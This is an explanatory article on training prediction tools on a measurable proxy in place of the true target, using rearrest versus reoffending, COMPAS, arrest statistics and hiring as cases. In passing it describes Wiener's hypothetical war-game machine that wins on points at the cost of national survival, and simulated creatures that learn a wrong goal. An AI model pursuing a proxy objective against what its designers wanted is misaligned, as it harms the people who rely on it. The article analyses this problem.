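# Optimising a measurable proxy instead of the true target, in policing and hiring

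## Targets, proxies and the gap between them

A proxy is a measurable quantity that people use in place of something they care about but cannot easily measure. Schools use test scores because nobody can directly measure how much a child has learned. Governments track GDP as a proxy for welfare. The blog post *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019) lists such pairs, including one from policing: "You want to know about crime, so you measure arrests."

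Proxies are older than computers, but machine learning has greatly expanded their use. A court deciding whether to release a defendant before trial wants to know whether that person will commit a crime in the meantime. An employer wants to know which applicants will do the job well. Neither has a record of what it wants to know. The court has arrest records and the employer has records of its own past decisions, so the people who build prediction tools for courts and employers often train them on those. The best-known examples are COMPAS, a risk score used in American courts, and a résumé screener that Amazon built and later abandoned.

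The *target* is the quantity that designers want to predict or improve, and the *proxy* is what they use instead. Sometimes the two are so close that the swap hardly matters, but sometimes the tool does a different job from the one its designers intended. The same blog post describes a medical model whose data depended on who had insurance, who could take time off work and who got an accurate diagnosis. The model largely separated people who use health care from people who don't.

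### How a model learns from a label

Most of these tools come from supervised learning, in which a computer fits a formula to past examples whose answers are already recorded. A tool for parole boards, for example, might be trained on a table with one row for each person released in earlier years. Some columns hold *features*, which are information available at release, such as age, the offence and the number of earlier convictions. Another column holds the *label*, the recorded outcome: 1 if police arrested the person again within two years, 0 if they did not.

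The model is a formula that turns the features into a number between 0 and 1. In the interview *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), the writer Brian Christian describes how a computer trains a neural network. The computer takes one example, compares the network's output with the recorded answer, and turns all the network's "knobs" slightly to move the output closer to that answer. After many examples, the settings also give decent predictions for new cases. A parole score may have six knobs and a neural network millions, but the principle is the same.

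To act on a prediction, someone has to add a decision rule, such as releasing everyone who scores below 0.3 or interviewing the fifty applicants with the highest scores.

Now write $Y$ for the target (the person reoffends) and $Y'$ for the proxy (police arrest the person again). Training picks the settings $\theta$ that minimise the average error

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y'_i\big)$$

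where $x_i$ stands for the features of person $i$, $y'_i$ for the label, $f_\theta(x_i)$ for the prediction, and $\ell$ for a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the label. $Y$ does not appear. No step of the procedure refers to it, and that includes the usual check for mistakes. Designers test a model on people they held back from training, but the answers on file for those people are values of $Y'$ too. A model can pass with excellent marks, and all the designers will have learned is how well it predicts arrests.

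With enough data, a flexible enough formula and a standard penalty, the prediction settles close to the true share of people with features $x$ whose label is 1. For rearrest, leaving wrongful arrests aside, that share is a product:

$$P(Y'=1\mid x)=P(Y=1\mid x)\times P(Y'=1\mid Y=1,\,x)$$

Here $P(Y=1\mid x)$ is the chance of reoffending, which the parole board asked about, and $P(Y'=1\mid Y=1,x)$ is the catch rate, the chance that police arrest someone who has reoffended. Suppose people in two towns reoffend at the same rate, 40%, and police catch half of the reoffenders in one town and a quarter in the other. A perfect model of rearrest would give scores of 20% and 10%, even though people in the two towns are equally likely to reoffend. If police caught a quarter in both towns, every score would be a quarter of the true chance of reoffending, but the order from riskiest to safest would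 still be right, and a board that only needs the order would lose nothing. The harm done by a gap between $Y$ and $Y'$ therefore depends a lot on whether the catch rate differs from one kind of person to another.

### The purpose put into the machine

The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. By the time its owner learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier, an enormous stock of unsalable bottles has bankrupted him.

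Another of Wiener's examples is closer to machine learning. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day control the button in a push-button war. Such a machine would have to learn from a war game, because enough real wars to train it would probably wipe out humanity first. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may win on points at the cost of everything else, including national survival. The war game is a proxy that its designers would use because they have no real outcomes to train on.

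Wiener advised making certain beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one people really want. He meant this for machines that act too fast for people to step in, whereas a parole board member can read a score and overrule it. But Wiener also pointed out that the power to intervene is no use without the information that tells people when to do so. To find out whether its scores are any good, a parole board would again consult the arrest record.

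AI researchers now call the problem of making systems do what people want the *alignment problem*. The *specification gap* is the difference between the objective that designers give a system and what they wanted from it. *The Alignment Problem* (Christian, 2020) covers courtroom and hiring software alongside far more ambitious systems. The book is about getting models to "above all, do what we want" (quoted in Grabb's 2024 review), and its cases include programs that cull résumés and algorithms that decide bail and parole. Shah's (2020) review lists COMPAS among the present-day problems in the book's opening part.

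Christian told Wiblin and Harris that parole classifiers with six parameters and language models with 100 billion belong to "the same project". He said that about half of the people he talked to while working on the book disagreed. One fair reason to disagree is that a weighted sum of six numbers cannot plan, and any harm it does depends on a judge or a board acting on it. But in both cases, people supplied a stand-in for what they wanted, and an optimisation procedure fitted the system to that stand-in. This similarity is narrower than a shared danger, yet it is enough to make the parole score an instance of the specification gap.

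Christian's heading also covers a different failure, in which a system does not learn the objective its designers gave it. On the podcast Tech Refactored, he counted face recognition among the alignment problems that are "already here", because its error rates vary greatly with gender and skin colour. The label in that case matches what the designers want to know, which is whether a photograph shows a certain person. The model learns it less well for some groups, partly because, as Grabb reports from the book, there is always less data about minorities. More examples of those faces would help, but more examples would not fix the problem in the two towns, where the model had already learned its label perfectly.

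Both failures look like bad advice, so it takes some work to tell which one has happened. Shah reproduces a passage from the book about a model trained on the records of pneumonia patients. The model had learned the rule that patients with a history of asthma are low-risk and can go home. The researchers showed this strange rule to doctors, who said the pattern was probably real. They explained that hospitals consider asthma so dangerous in pneumonia patients that they admit asthmatics at once, probably to intensive care, and asthmatics therefore die less often than others. The model had correctly learned its label, death under the usual care, but the hospital needed to know who would be safe without that care. A more accurate model would have had the same specification gap.

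A system that acts on goals of its own can fail to learn its objective by learning a different goal, which alignment researchers call an inner alignment problem. Shah's example is a simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, in which small virtual creatures inherited a reward function (a built-in scheme of likes and dislikes) and learned during their lives to get as much reward as they could. Creatures that liked trees survived because trees hid them from predators. Selection for survival therefore produced a liking for trees, and as the creatures got better at pursuing what they liked, they stopped leaving the trees and starved. The example is slightly awkward because they starved only after they were old enough to reproduce, so in evolutionary terms they had not failed. A parole score has no likes or dislikes, so when it fails to learn its label, the result is ordinary prediction error.

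### Kerr, Goodhart and Campbell

By the 1970s, researchers in management, economics and psychology were familiar with the idea that a measure can lead people away from what they wanted. Steven Kerr, a management scholar, wrote in 1975 about the folly of rewarding A while hoping for B. In one of his examples, universities hope for good teaching but reward publications. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) adapted Kerr's title for algorithms in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*. Using examples from health care, they argue that an algorithm trained on a mismeasured proxy can reproduce and scale up racial bias, and that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others.

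Also in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart made the remark now known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original wording, which is that an "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. *What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

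The best-known version of Goodhart's law, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. The blog post *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* argues that Goodhart can't have meant this, since he advised on the 1989 New Zealand law that began modern inflation targeting. Strathern uses "target" for the number people aim at, which this section calls the proxy. In this section, the target is what that number was supposed to measure.

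Donald Campbell, a psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, stated a similar law for public statistics in the mid-1970s. The more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure they face to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. One of Campbell's examples was the clearance rate, the share of crimes that police solve. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, and these confessions raised the clearance rate.

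All three were writing about people who respond to a measure. A supervised model can go wrong without any such response, because the difference between $Y$ and $Y'$ is already in the training data, even if every officer and manager behaves as though the model did not exist. Any effect of their response is additional.

### Kinds of proxy, and why designers use them

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, distinguishes three ways in which a proxy can depart from what people value. A *subset proxy* covers only some of the features that matter, as when a person who cares about health counts steps. A proxy can also include all the right features and give them the wrong weights: if the true value is $\alpha x+\beta y$ and nobody knows $\alpha$ and $\beta$, people may settle for $x+y$. A *correlated proxy* measures something else altogether, in the belief that it goes up and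 down with the thing they care about. (In this passage "features" are aspects of the world that contribute to its value, not columns in a training table.)

Rearrest is a correlated proxy for reoffending, because an arrest is an act by the police, an offence is an act by the released person, and neither is part of the other. Neth's formal model deals with subset proxies, and its assumptions have to be relaxed somewhat to include correlated ones. Its theorems about when optimising a proxy backfires therefore apply less directly to arrests than to step counts.

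Past hires are harder to classify. The employer has a record of the hiring decision rather than of how well somebody works, so the label is a correlated proxy as well. But it also involves the other two kinds of proxy, because the manager who made the decision saw only part of what makes a good employee, perhaps a CV and an hour of conversation, and then weighed that part in their own way. An employer who suspects the weights are wrong can try to correct them, but can't recover from the file what the manager never saw.

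Developers often train a model on a proxy because they can't measure the target. In *Brian Christian on the Challenges of Integrating Human Values into AI Systems*, an interview with CITRIS, the University of California's technology institute, Christian compares two scores that a court might want before a trial. One predicts whether the defendant will fail to appear. The court knows by definition when that happens, so the label and the target are the same. The other predicts whether the defendant will commit a nonviolent offence while awaiting trial. The police never hear about the vast majority of nonviolent offences, so even a careful search of the court's files would not find them.

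In other cases the target can be observed, but only after a delay. An employer may need years to find out who was a good hire, while the list of people it hired is available today. Observing the target can also be expensive. A firm could hire applicants at random, watch how they do, and train a model on the results, if it were willing to pay for the bad hires. Neth argues that paying to find and pursue the true value is worthwhile only if the cost is no greater than the value lost by maximising the proxy. By this rule a flawed proxy can be the right one to use. But the rule is hard to apply, because the size of the loss depends on the target, and a designer who could measure the target would not have needed the proxy.

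### The other meaning of "proxy"

In discrimination law, and in much writing about fair algorithms, a proxy is usually a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic such as race. A lender that looks at applicants' postcodes but never asks about race may still sort them by race, because in many cities people of different races live in different districts. The postcode is one of the inputs, $x$, while rearrest, as a proxy for reoffending, is the label. It is simplest to call the postcode a feature and keep "proxy" for the stand-in for the outcome.

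The two problems also need different remedies. Deleting the postcode does not fix the label, and a postcode would still carry information about race even if the label were perfect. The problems can also make each other worse. If police catch a larger share of offenders in one postcode than in another, the postcode helps to predict rearrest even if it is unrelated to reoffending, so a model trained to predict rearrest will give it weight.

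## How an offence becomes an arrest

Whether police catch a larger share of offenders in some places than in others is a factual question, and the answer depends on other people's choices as well as those of the police. Many offences never lead to an arrest because the victim decided not to call the police.

### From offence to conviction

Suppose a man on parole punches someone outside a bar. Before this can appear in his file, somebody has to notice the crime and tell the police, an officer has to record it as a crime, and the police have to find and arrest him. A prosecutor then decides whether to charge him, and a court decides whether to convict.

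Many offences, unlike an assault, have no victim to notice them. The buyer and the seller in a drug deal both want it to happen, and a driver who speeds down an empty road hurts nobody. Police find out about such offences mainly by looking for them, so the record of them depends on where police look.

For crimes that do have a victim, the United States has a source of data that doesn't depend on the police. In the National Crime Victimization Survey, interviewers ask a nationwide sample of people aged 12 or over which crimes they have suffered in the past six months, including any they never reported. The totals depend partly on how the interviewers ask. In 2024 the Bureau of Justice Statistics, the Justice Department's statistical agency, gave half the sample its old questionnaire and the other half a new one. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) used the old one to estimate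 6.7 million violent victimisations that year (a victimisation is one victim's experience of one crime). *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025* (Truman and Tapp, 2026) reported 8.2 million from the new one. The difference was generally greater for crimes that people tend not to report, as *The National Crime Victimization Survey For 2025 Is Out* (Asher, 2026) pointed out. The estimate for rape and sexual assault was about 561,000 with the old questionnaire and 911,000 with the new one, while the estimate for robbery barely differed. The number of offences, which is the denominator of any catch rate, is therefore an estimate.

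Once a victim knows about a crime, the victim or someone else, such as a witness, a relative or a school official, has to tell the police. Victims may keep quiet because they fear reprisal, don't want to get the offender into trouble, expect no help from the police, or think the matter private or trivial. Tapp and Coen found that in 2024 people reported 48% of violent victimisations and 30% of property crimes to the police. The share was 75% for car theft, 69% for aggravated assault (the more serious kind), 40% for simple assault and 24% for rape and sexual assault. People reported 22% of violent crimes against victims aged 12 to 17, compared with 58% of those against victims aged 65 or over.

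The figures for individual types of offence are not very reliable. The estimated share of robberies reported to police rose from 42% to 73% in one year, and robbery victims are unlikely to have changed their habits that fast. The 2024 estimates are less precise than usual because only half the sample answered the old questionnaire.

The police then decide what to record. Officers may conclude that no crime took place, and Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, cite evidence that the FBI's incident database omits these "unfounded" cases. Comparing the victim survey with police records can help reveal losses at this stage. Remrey and Tinney (2026), in *The Nation's Two Crime Measures, 2015–2024*, make this comparison for violent crime other than simple assault. In 2024, the survey estimated 8.9 such crimes per 1,000 people. Victims said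 the police knew of 5.3 per 1,000, while police agencies recorded 3.7 per 1,000.

Police surely lose some reports, but the gap of about 30% between the survey's count of reported crimes and the police count of recorded ones doesn't show how many, because the two counts cover different people. Police records include homicides, robberies of shops, and crimes against young children, homeless people and prisoners, and the survey covers none of these. In 2020, the same comparison gave 2.8 crimes reported and 3.8 recorded. If the gap measured lost reports, that would mean police recorded hundreds of thousands of crimes that nobody had reported.

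Police may then "clear" the crime by arresting someone, or by "exceptional means" if they know who did it but can't make an arrest, for example because the offender has died or the victim won't cooperate. According to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026), police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes (which exclude simple assault) and 17.4% of reported property crimes in 2025. They made an estimated 414,000 arrests for about 1.12 million violent crimes, or 37 for every 100. Arrests don't match clearances one for one, because one arrest can clear several crimes, as it did with Campbell's confessing burglars, and one crime can lead to several arrests.

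Multiplying the share of crimes reported to police by the share of recorded crimes cleared gives a rough estimate of the share of all crimes that are cleared. Victims said that police knew of 60% of violent crimes other than simple assault. With a clearance share of 47%, a little under 30% of these crimes would be cleared. For property crime, the estimate is about 5%. These estimates combine data from two different years and assume that police record every report. They would also be lower if the old questionnaire missed as much crime as the new one suggests.

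After an arrest, prosecutors and courts decide whether the case continues. The FBI summary has chapters on clearances and arrests but none on charges or convictions, so it doesn't show what share of cases are lost at these stages. These cases also differ from real offences that go unrecorded because the victim stays silent. A prosecutor may drop an assault case because the witnesses have left, even though the suspect threw the punch, or because the police arrested the wrong man.

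### Rearrest, reconviction and reincarceration

Parole boards want to predict recidivism, a return to crime. In *Recidivism*, a review from John Jay College in New York, Das and Butts (2026) list four official measures of it: rearrest, reconviction, reincarceration and the revocation of probation or parole. Each agency measures recidivism at the stage where it keeps records, so police track rearrests, probation offices track revocations and prison administrators track readmissions.

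Whether somebody counts as a recidivist can depend on the measure. If prosecutors drop the case against the man outside the bar, he counts as rearrested but not reconvicted. Another parolee who commits no crime but keeps missing appointments may go back to prison for a "technical violation" of parole, and would then count as reincarcerated without a new offence. Das and Butts cite a 2022 survey by the Council of State Governments, in which 32 states used actual returns to prison as a key measure and 29 included revocations that could lead to prison. Definitions of absconding also vary. Some places have traditionally counted anyone who failed to report for six months or more, while others counted only absences that ended in a return to prison.

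Rearrest counts also depend on how long an agency follows people, and it will almost always find more in 24 months than in six. The US Sentencing Commission followed people who began federal probation in 2005 and found that police rearrested just over a third of them within eight years. The median time to rearrest was 21 months, so the Commission would have found only half as many recidivists if it had stopped then. Reconvictions take longer to appear because cases must first go through the courts.

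Training a model on convictions instead of arrests would remove some of the mistaken arrests. But because a conviction nearly always starts with an arrest, the data would still omit offences that police never solved, and any difference in catch rates between two groups would carry over into the convictions. Prosecutors and courts would also add errors of their own.

Researchers can also ask people in confidence what they have done. This picks up offences that no agency knows about, but Das and Butts point out that people may not answer accurately or honestly, depending on the setting and the status of their case. Any of these measures can stand in for reoffending only if it captures reoffending well enough, a property psychologists call construct validity.

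### The arithmetic of arrest

As before, $Y=1$ means that a person reoffends and $Y'=1$ that police arrest them again. Police sometimes arrest people who have done nothing, so the full formula adds a second term for them to the earlier product of the chance of reoffending and the catch rate:

$$P(Y'=1)=P(Y=1)\,P(Y'=1\mid Y=1)+P(Y=0)\,P(Y'=1\mid Y=0)$$

If two groups each contain 1,000 released people, and 200 people in each group reoffend once, both groups have a reoffending rate of 20%. If 30% of the offences in the first group lead to an arrest, but only 15% in the second, police arrest 60 people in the first group and 30 in the second, so the rearrest rates are 6% and 3%. Anyone who has only the arrest records will see the first group as twice as risky as the second.

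The same file could also result if police caught 30% of reoffenders in both groups and the second group reoffended half as often as the first (10%). Nothing in the file shows which explanation is right. Equal rearrest rates don't prove equal behaviour either. A group with a 20% reoffending rate and a 15% catch rate has the same 3% rearrest rate as a group with a 10% reoffending rate and a 30% catch rate. Separating reoffending from the catch rate requires a measure of offending that doesn't depend on arrests.

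Wrongful arrests can make the first group look more or less risky relative to the second. If police also arrest 1% of the 800 people in each group who did nothing, the arrest rates become 6.8% and 3.8%, and the first group looks about 1.8 times as risky. If they arrest 2% of the innocent people in the first group and none in the second, the rates are 7.6% and 3%, and the first group looks about 2.5 times as risky. Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that wrongful arrests may be a considerable share of all arrests even for the most serious offences, but they could not identify those arrests in their data.

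The example also assumes one offence per person. Real reoffenders vary a lot, and this makes the proxy better than the clearance figures suggest. Suppose 5% of thefts lead to an arrest. Someone who steals once has a 5% chance of arrest. Someone who steals twenty times has a chance of

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

of at least one, if the police have the same chance each time. A two-year rearrest label will therefore miss most one-time thieves and catch most persistent ones, and a parole board may care more about the persistent ones anyway. The calculation is somewhat generous, because frequent offenders seem to be harder to catch for any single crime. Fogliato and colleagues mention research on a small group who commit more than 100 crimes a year and run a low risk of arrest.

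### Drugs and speeding

*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) argues that police enforcement varies between neighbourhoods, using two studies that measured offending separately from arrests or tickets. In one of them, Beckett and colleagues estimated the racial mix of people who deliver drugs in Seattle from survey data and ethnographic observation (fieldwork among the people they were studying). Police had concentrated their resources in certain parts of the city, and as a result Black people who delivered drugs were arrested at a higher rate than White people who did.

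Cai and colleagues did something similar for speeding, using mobile phone movements to estimate how much of it occurred in each neighbourhood. The number of tickets still varied between neighbourhoods after they adjusted for the amount of speeding. The phone data are probably the more reliable of the two measures, since they don't depend on what people admit to or what a fieldworker happens to see. The Seattle study is more relevant to risk scores, because a drug arrest goes into a criminal record.

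National drug figures show a pattern similar to Seattle's. The Sentencing Project's *One in Five*, a report from an advocacy group that campaigns against mass imprisonment, compares federal survey data on drug use with arrest data. In 2018, Black Americans used marijuana at 1.2 times the rate of White Americans and were 3.6 times as likely to be arrested for possessing it, which works out to about three times as many arrests per user. This is a crude catch rate because it ignores how often people smoke and whether they do it at home or on the street, but differences in use alone don't explain the arrests. A simulation of police patrols in Oakland starts from the same mismatch between drug use and arrests.

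Racial differences in police stops seem to depend a lot on how much discretion officers have. The Sentencing Project describes a study by Charles Epp and colleagues of police stops in Kansas City in 2003 and 2004. Stops for safety reasons, such as running a red light, did not differ significantly by race. Stops did differ by race when officers used something minor, such as a broken light, as a pretext to investigate the driver.

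### Arrests for violent crime

Police have much less choice about whether to make an arrest after a stabbing, which is one reason some criminologists trust arrests for violent crime more than other arrests. Allen Beck and Alfred Blumstein argued in 2018 that such arrests could be an almost racially unbiased measure of who commits violent crime. Fogliato and colleagues disagree, but they set out the evidence for this view fairly. Besides the limits on police discretion, they cite several studies of violent offences known to police that found lower arrest rates for Black offenders than for White ones. They also note that the racial mix of people arrested for violent crime roughly matches the mix that victims describe in surveys.

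The agreement with victims is the most persuasive part, because a victim can describe an attacker whether or not the police ever get involved. If a group makes up a share $s$ of offenders and police catch its members at a rate $c_1$ and everyone else at a rate $c_2$, the group's share of arrests will be

$$\frac{s\,c_1}{s\,c_1+(1-s)\,c_2}$$

The group's share of arrests equals its share of the violence, $s$, only when police are equally likely to catch offenders inside and outside the group. If the group commits 30% of the violence and police are twice as likely to catch its offenders, it will make up 46% of arrests. A difference of that size would be hard to miss in national figures.

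Other evidence that doesn't depend on arrests also suggests that Black Americans' overrepresentation among people arrested for violence starts before the police act. In 2024, victims who could describe the offender's race said the offender was Black in 28% of violent incidents, according to Tapp and Coen, while Black people made up 12% of the population. Black Americans were 9.3 times as likely as White Americans to die by homicide in 2020, and most killers are of the same race as their victims. The Sentencing Project, which is not inclined to defend the police, accepts that higher arrest rates for certain violent crimes correspond to higher rates of offending, and attributes the difference to concentrated poverty. It also quotes Blumstein and Beck's often-repeated finding that differences in arrest rates explain 70% to 80% of Black overrepresentation in prison. That finding covers only what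 happens between arrest and prison, so it can't show whether the arrests were a fair sample of the offences.

Matching national totals could still hide large local differences that cancel out. Fogliato and colleagues looked for such differences in incident reports that police agencies sent to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. They used data from the 16 states that submitted all their crime data in this form, and kept incidents with one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or White. This left about 3.5 million incidents, more than three quarters of them simple assaults. They checked whether each incident had led to an arrest.

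| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders | Average gap within states (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% | 2 |
| Rape | 27% | 25% | 2 |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% | 11 |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% | 6 |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% | 6 |

Arrest rates for murder and rape were similar for White and Black offenders. For robbery and assault, they were generally higher for White offenders, but comparing offenders within the same state removes much of the raw difference.

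Within a state, most of the remaining gap between arrest rates for Black and White offenders comes from differences between cities. In Memphis, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest, and police identified 89% of the offenders as Black. In and around Nashville, the arrest rate was 54%, and 57% of the offenders were Black. Within each city, Black and White offenders had similar arrest rates. But Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's incidents with a Black offender and only 5% of those with a White offender, so its low arrest rate reduced the state's rate for Black offenders and barely changed the rate for White offenders. Detroit had the same effect in Michigan, with an arrest rate of 20% compared with 43% in the rest of the state.

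Memphis and Nashville roughly match the two hypothetical towns, one where police catch a quarter of reoffenders and one where they catch half. The cities' real catch rates must be lower, because these percentages leave out unreported assaults. States differed even more, with fewer than 35% of simple assaults leading to an arrest in Arkansas and 82% in Vermont. The type of offence mattered as much as the place. Across the states, an average of 73% of murders led to an arrest but only 29% of rapes did, so a released person who commits rape is far less likely to be rearrested than one who commits murder.

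It is less clear why police make fewer arrests in places with more Black offenders. Those places had more officers per resident, but not per incident. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into less serious crimes against Black victims, or that residents with good reason to distrust the police may cooperate less. They could not test the second idea properly because the FBI's data include little information about cooperation. Some of the variation may also come from how agencies report incidents, since an agency that sent the FBI only the incidents it had solved would appear to have a very high arrest rate.

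The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of the offender's race by comparing incidents with similar circumstances. In a standard regression, the odds of arrest were about 27% higher for White offenders in robbery and only 3% or 4% higher in assault, with no significant difference for murder or rape. When they repeated the analysis on different subsets of the incidents, the estimated effect of being White was usually positive if the victim was White, and weaker or even negative if the victim was Black. The effect would have stayed roughly constant if the regression had described arrests well. Fogliato and colleagues concluded that any single number for the effect of race would be misleading, including those in earlier studies that used similar methods.

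Lantz and Wenger also found that incidents with Black offenders were less likely to end in an arrest. But when they looked only at incidents that Black and White offenders had committed together, the result reversed, and the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. Partners in the same crime share the same victim, place and police force, so this comparison removes many differences whose effects a regression would have to estimate. However, such incidents may not be typical of violent crime.

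Arrest rates are lower for Black offenders in robbery and assault, yet the national racial mix of arrests roughly matches what victims describe. Differences in reporting may partly explain this. Most violence is between people of the same race, and Fogliato and colleagues cite evidence that crimes against Black victims are generally more likely to reach the police. More reports could roughly offset fewer arrests per report. The 16 states may also differ from the rest of the country. They don't include California, Texas or New York, and most Hispanic people are recorded as White in the data.

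### Which way the error runs

A risk score is about a particular person in a particular town, where the chance that an offence leads to an arrest can be half or double what it is elsewhere, though Beck and Blumstein may well be right about the average. Arrests overstate Black Americans' share of drug offending. For robbery and assault in the 16 states, arrests understate their share of the offences known to police, and for murder and rape they reflect it about accurately. A label that counts any rearrest combines all of these. Police made more than a million drug arrests in 2019, against an estimated 414,000 arrests for serious violent crime in 2025, so the result depends heavily on which arrests a designer counts.

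Correcting the label by guesswork is therefore risky. In the example with rearrest rates of 6% and 3%, suppose a designer assumes that the second group is heavily policed and halves its rate to compensate. The adjusted rates are 6% and 1.5%, a fourfold difference between two groups that reoffend equally often. Fogliato and colleagues warn that a correction that ignores how race, offending and arrest are related may make disparities worse.

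Criminologists have studied racial differences in arrest extensively but know much less about how far those differences end up in risk scores. Neil and Zanger-Tishler (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias in Criminal Risk Assessment*, reviewed this research and found that most tests for racial bias in risk scores effectively treat arrests as an unbiased measure of crime. They describe several ways in which biased arrest records could bias a score, but found that few researchers had tried to measure the size of the effect. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) are among the few who have, using a method that starts by estimating how many offences the arrest records miss.

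## What a risk score trained on rearrest learns

Researchers have argued more about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) than about any other risk score. Northpointe, which now trades as equivant, sells it. In Broward County, Florida, most people booked into jail answer a COMPAS questionnaire. The news organisation ProPublica reported that the scores come from 137 questions, which defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. But according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, most of those questions concern a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. Race is not an input. The formula is a trade secret, though Northpointe has said that it includes education and whether the person has a job.

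The software gives each defendant separate scores for recidivism, violent recidivism and failure to appear in court. Each score runs from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 is low risk, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. Broward County uses them mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Elsewhere, scores of this kind also affect sentences. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) listed nine states where judges received them at sentencing, including Arizona, Kentucky and Wisconsin.

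Northpointe tells users in its guide that the recidivism score predicts "a new misdemeanor or felony offense" within two years. But when the company tested the score in 2009, it measured offending by counting arrests that led to fingerprinting and a criminal charge.

### The dispute over Broward County

In 2016, ProPublica published the best-known test of COMPAS and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Reporters obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. They searched the county clerk's records for new cases up to April 2016, ignoring traffic tickets and arrests for missing a court date. To compare errors by race, they used 7,214 people and a two-year follow-up, and treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of recidivism.

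| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, medium or high score | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, medium or high score | 1,369 | 505 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of medium and high scorers with a new arrest | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate, the share of people with no new arrest who had a medium or high score, was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for White defendants. The false negative rate, the share of people with a new arrest who had a low score, was much higher for White defendants. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a medium or high score in a regression that adjusted for age, sex, earlier crimes and later rearrest.

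When ProPublica assembled these data, it mistakenly dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had no new arrest, but kept them if they had one. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that this inflated the overall rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. It had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, because the first is calculated only among people with no new arrest and the second only among people with one.

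Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* rejected the conclusion that the company's scores were racially biased. It argued that the test should be whether medium and high scorers of each race had about the same rearrest rate. ProPublica's own figures for those rates, 63% and 59%, are close. Other researchers compared rearrest rates at each score and found that COMPAS was calibrated, meaning that people with the same score had about the same rearrest rate whatever their race. But ProPublica found that Black defendants had somewhat higher rearrest rates than White defendants in every risk category, so if anything the scores slightly understated Black defendants' chance of rearrest.

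A score generally can't pass both tests when the recorded rates differ. If a group's rearrest rate is $p$, the share of its flagged members who are rearrested is $v$, and its false negative rate is $m$, then its false positive rate has to be

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{1-v}{v}\times(1-m)$$

If $v$ and $m$ are the same for two groups, the group with the higher $p$ has the higher false positive rate. For example, with $v$ at 60% and $m$ at 40%, a group with a 50% rearrest rate has a false positive rate of 40%, and a group with a 40% rearrest rate has one of about 27%. The false positive rates are equal only if the rearrest rates are equal or prediction is perfect. In ProPublica's data, the rearrest rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for White defendants.

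Much of the later debate was about which test of fairness is the right one, but both sides checked the score against rearrest rather than reoffending. A score can be perfectly calibrated for rearrest and badly calibrated for reoffending. If 20% of the people with a certain score are rearrested in each of the two towns where police catch half and a quarter of reoffenders, the score is calibrated for rearrest. Yet 40% of those people reoffended in the first town and 80% in the second.

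The false positive rates have the same problem. Some of the 805 Black defendants and 349 White defendants whom ProPublica counted as false positives had probably committed crimes that nobody recorded, in which case the score was right about them. Nobody knows how many in each group had done so, so the true gap between the two groups' rates could be larger or smaller than the one ProPublica published.

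Even the story that opened ProPublica's coverage depends on the arrest record. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with some juvenile misdemeanours, took a child's bicycle and scooter and scored 8. Vernon Prater, a White 41-year-old with convictions for armed robbery, shoplifted tools and scored 3. Two years later, Prater was in prison for a large theft and Borden had no new charges. Angwin and colleagues wrote that Borden "did not reoffend", which is probably true, but they had checked only whether anyone had charged her.

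### When more data makes predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that the "kitchen sink" approach, giving a model every available feature, can fail when the label is biased. The approach is common advice in machine learning because a useful feature should improve the predictions, and the model should learn to ignore a useless one. Their main example of this failure is a feature for neighbourhood.

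Suppose two people each have two prior arrests. One lives where police make an arrest for half of all offences, and the other where they make an arrest for a quarter. Two arrests suggest about four offences for the first person and about eight for the second, so the person from the more lightly policed area has probably committed more crime.

Past behaviour is only a rough guide to the future, so a sensible forecast for each person lies somewhere between their own past and the average. If the average in both areas is four offences, and the forecast is halfway between the two, the first person will commit about four more offences and the second about six. Police will then arrest the first person about twice (half of four) and the second about 1.5 times (a quarter of six). The person in the heavily policed area is therefore expected to commit fewer crimes but be arrested more often.

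A model that uses only past arrests gives these two people the same score. If it also uses their neighbourhoods, it correctly predicts more arrests for the first person. This makes its scores better at predicting arrest but worse at predicting crime, because they now rank the two people in the wrong order.

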